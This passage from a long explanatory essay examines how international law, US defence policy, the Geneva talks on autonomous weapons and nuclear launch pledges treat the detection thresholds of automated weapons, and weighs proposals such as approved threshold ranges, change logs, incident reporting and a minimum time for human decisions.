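The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, though many of its rules bind them as customary law. The United States long disputed that the presumption of civilian status was one of those rules, until the Pentagon added a version of it to its law-of-war manual in July 2023. Britain ratified the protocol with a statement that the presumption about persons applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

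None of these rules contains a number or mentions sensor settings. The duty of precaution probably matters most for thresholds, because it requires only what is feasible, and that depends on the time available. An operator with five seconds can verify almost nothing, while the officer who chose the setting may have had weeks and could have looked up how many airliners use the sector. On that reading, the people who prepare a weapon have a greater legal duty than those who fire it. For flight 752, the people with the greater duty would include the authorities who kept Tehran's airport open.

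The law also does not cover many of the errors that thresholds cause. The rule of distinction protects civilians, so a battery that shoots down an allied fighter does not break it. The incidents involving the Tornado and the two F/A-18s were matters for military discipline and rules of engagement, as the incident involving three F-15s over Kuwait presumably is. Outside armed conflict, as at El Paso, stricter domestic law and human rights law apply. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation separately requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but preserves their right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

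A mistaken attack is not automatically a crime. Courts judge an attacker on the information available at the time, and the statute of the International Criminal Court excuses a mistake of fact if it means the accused lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. An operator who honestly mistakes an airliner for a cruise missile has not intentionally attacked civilians. It is less clear whether a state can plead mistaken self-defence. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that the test of necessity for self-defence is "strict and objective". That counts against an excuse of honest error, but the case concerned deliberate attacks on oil platforms, and lawyers still disagree. After the Vincennes shot down flight 655, the United States claimed self-defence. In a 1996 settlement, it paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting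 legal liability.

Automation also makes it harder to judge whether a mistake was reasonable. The Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system, so arguably their belief was reasonable and the people who wrote the criteria and the training were at fault. But those people were not in the control station and had no belief about that particular aircraft.

### How certain an attacker must be

The usual legal test is whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied such a test in the *Galić* case in 2003. A rule that forbade attack in case of any doubt would forbid every attack based on radar, because there is always some doubt about a radar track. Governments sometimes require more than reasonable belief as a matter of policy. For drone strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration in 2013 required "near certainty" that the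 target was present and that no civilians would die. Neither the legal test nor this policy sets a percentage for how sure the attacker must be.

Some people want the law to set a numerical threshold. They argue that a machine must have a number anyway, so a legal figure would only reveal the one already in use, and that it would stop two units from applying very different standards under the same wording. The table shows what such a figure would mean for the bell-curve system. For each required probability, it gives the threshold at which an object that only just passes has that probability of being an attack, followed by the share of attacks detected.

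| Required certainty | One object in 10,000 is an attack | One object in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.42 (94%) | 2.50 (99%) |
| 50% | 4.34 (74%) | 3.42 (94%) |
| 90% | 4.78 (59%) | 3.86 (87%) |
| 99.9% | 5.72 (23%) | 4.80 (58%) |

A law that required 90% certainty would make this defence miss about four attacks in ten in quiet times. Few governments would accept that miss rate for incoming missiles, though many might accept it for strikes on individuals.

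Opponents of writing a numerical certainty requirement into law have good technical grounds as well as legal ones. The threshold needed to meet the requirement depends on the base rate of attacks, which nobody knows, and a commander who wants to fire can always assume a higher rate. A classifier's score is often not a probability. The requirement is also ambiguous, because it could apply to each target or to all targets together. If one object in 10,000 is an attack, a threshold of about 4.30 makes 90% of all alarms real, but an object that barely passes has only a 45% chance of being an attack. An army could therefore truthfully report 90% certainty while firing at some objects that were more likely to be harmless.

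Lawyers add that the certainty a reasonable commander needs depends on what is at stake, how many people might die by mistake and whether waiting would bring better evidence. A single required level of certainty would be too strict for some attacks and too lax for others, and attackers might stop checking once they had reached it. These objections seem right about one figure for all weapons. They are weaker against requiring each armed force to record, for each class of target, the certainty its own settings imply and the base rate it assumed. A reviewer could then dispute the assumed base rate.

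### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Edwards (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*, says its purpose is to prevent unintended engagements by mitigating failures. The directive sets requirements and, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023), bans no particular weapon. According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite added a go/no-go flowchart and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise saw the rewrite as more a clarification than a change.

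The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it sets no numerical threshold. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, so many of the fastest-reacting weapons do not need this review. The directive calls for new tests after a system changes, but these would be needed for a new threshold only if the Pentagon counts it as a change.

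On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review from then on. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 version seems to be the latest one in public.

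NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which sounds like veto mode, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

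Congress may write stricter rules into law. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require ways for people to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows that negotiators are still working on a final text. The requirement to record selection logic comes closest to a rule on thresholds, because it is hard to record why a system chose a target without recording the score the target had to exceed.

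### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any state can block a result. An expert group met twice in 2026, and in September 128 states agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to use the group's "elements for an instrument" to negotiate a binding protocol within one year.

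The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate for a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations a month earlier. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says that more than 100 states wanted a treaty, the United States opposed binding rules, and Russia dragged out the talks.

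None of these accounts mentions a rule on thresholds, though they cover related questions. Anews explains that an autonomous weapon attacks on the basis of sensor data and "predefined target characteristics", whether or not it uses AI. A Patriot in automatic mode fits that description, with its classification criteria serving as the target characteristics. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If the new instrument includes this ban, negotiators could define unpredictability partly by whether anyone has measured how a weapon's errors change near its chosen threshold.

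### Pledges on nuclear launch

Promises about nuclear weapons are simpler but narrower than they may seem. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia appears to have made no comparable pledge. The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang adds that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, which a separate bill would do.

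These pledges are not enforceable treaties, and none of them sets a threshold for a warning. People controlled every American launch decision in 1979 and 1980, yet aircraft still took off in response to false data. Requiring a human to make the launch decision does not affect when a computer displays 200 missiles or how many minutes remain to respond. The 2022 wording goes furthest because it also covers the information used to make the decision, including warning data, but it doesn't say how a person should check that data. Still, requiring a human decision prevents the worst outcome of a false alarm, in which a machine retaliates by itself.

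### Rules for the settings themselves

The simplest proposal is an approved range. Testers would establish how a weapon performs at thresholds between, say, 0.90 and 0.98, and commanders could choose freely within those limits. The range would limit commanders' flexibility when a new type of missile appears, because it may score only 0.85, below any threshold they could set. An emergency override could deal with this if a higher headquarters had to confirm it within hours. A more awkward problem is that an enemy who learns the range can design missiles that score just below it and decoys that score just above it. The range would therefore have to stay classified, and the public would have to rely on inspectors and legislators with clearance.

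Approved threshold ranges would also close a gap in safety review that faster procurement may open. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. The memo bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. In the invented trials of the counter-drone gun, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 raised false alarms from 1 to 75. If that does not count as a material change, a gun could pass its review at 0.95 and then be used at 0.85 without another. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. A rule on thresholds could likewise require a signed explanation from any officer who lowers one.

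Such signatures would go into a log of changes, with the old and new values, the reason and the expected rise in false alarms. Some similar records are already required. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 teams that use AI to write or test Pentagon software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. People must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. That guidance concerns code, so it may not cover an officer who changes a threshold. A log of thresholds should also include the software version, because a threshold value means little without it. A fair objection is that logging will make officers cautious about changing a setting when they should, but without a log, an inquiry may be unable to establish what sensor evidence the weapon's threshold required.

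With a time limit, raised sensitivity would lapse unless someone renewed it. In the earlier model of two nervous opponents, alarms could keep setting each other off once alerts lasted longer than about 20 hours, though the real figure could be very different. The main objections are that renewal becomes a habit and that an attacker who knows the schedule can wait for the lapse. Requiring new evidence for each renewal makes habitual renewal less likely, and varying the expiry time makes the lapse harder to predict.

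The formula *A*/(*A* + *M*) gives interception and retaliation separate thresholds because the two actions do very different harm when mistaken. Under a rule with separate thresholds, the launch of an interceptor would never count as evidence of an attack. An officer considering retaliation would have to reassess the sensor data or rely on evidence of an impact on the ground. Some commanders will object that this lets the attacker fire a second salvo before facing retaliation. That is a real drawback against artillery, which can move within minutes. The rule also has to treat an interception that could kill a pilot more like retaliation than like shooting at a rocket.

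Incident reporting has the best support from past cases. NORAD kept no count of its computer errors, the Army did not act on test results that foreshadowed the Patriot shootdowns, and other ships had the Gettysburg's identification problem. The Senate bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Officers may hide near misses to protect their careers, and a full list of failures would be valuable to an enemy. Classifying the repository and protecting those who report from punishment would partly address these problems. But a classified repository would not warn allies, and the Tornado and Kuwait shootdowns both happened between allies. The repository should also record hours of operation, which are needed to calculate incident rates.

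Crisis hotlines are the oldest of these ideas. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A call is too slow to stop an exchange that takes seconds, and the caller may be lying, but it can keep one side's alert from raising the other's over the following hours. The message also has to reach the officers at the radar, which Norway's warning about its rocket failed to do.

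All these measures are easier to apply within one country than between enemies. An inspector can count missile silos, but an operator can change a threshold after the inspector leaves. A government can use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to check that its own weapons carry the software version that passed testing, but an enemy could show the hash of one program and load another. A treaty would therefore do better to restrict things that outsiders can observe, such as where automatic weapons are deployed, and leave the settings to national rules.

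### A legal minimum of human involvement

Those who want the law to guarantee a human role argue that policy is too easy to change. A directive that has been ordered rewritten within 90 days is a good example. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that autonomy is most useful when events move fast or communications fail, but that in those conditions a learned classifier is also most likely to be wrong and nobody is in a position to notice. The group warns that a human role becomes much harder to add once armed forces have bought such weapons and built their plans around them. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defences would be exempt.

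Others object in principle to machines killing people. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who held that a human should "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

Five seconds would have made little difference in the known cases, because the crews involved in the Iron Dome launches and the shootdowns of flight 752 and the Tornado all had at least that long. The exemption would also cover most missile defences, so the rule would mainly affect loitering munitions and other weapons that can wait. It might help with those weapons if they held fire unless the operator approved. In veto mode, where a weapon fires unless the operator stops it, a five-second countdown would comply with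 the rule but still let the weapon fire if the operator was distracted. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Heller disputes the assumption that people are the safer choice. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and masters fear and anger, while decades of psychological research show that real people fall short of this, especially in danger and uncertainty. He thinks it is "only a matter of time" before machines comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. The Vincennes case strongly supports his argument, because the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing while frightened crew members reported that it was descending.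 If he is right, a law that always required human approval could lead to more civilian deaths.

One proposal is to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which moves human judgement from each attack to the approval of the weapon. This suits thresholds rather well, because the threshold setting has often determined the outcome by the time an alarm sounds. But certification would rely heavily on testing, which can support only moderate claims of reliability, and each new threshold or software version might need a new certificate. Any error that certification missed would also be repeated in every copy of the weapon.

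Heller's claim about future machines is a forecast, and designers have been confident before, as with the Patriot that classified a Tornado jet as a missile. The objection to autonomous weapons he considers most persuasive is that democratic governments may find it easier to go to war if machines reduce the number of soldiers and civilians who die, though he says this applies to most modern weapons.
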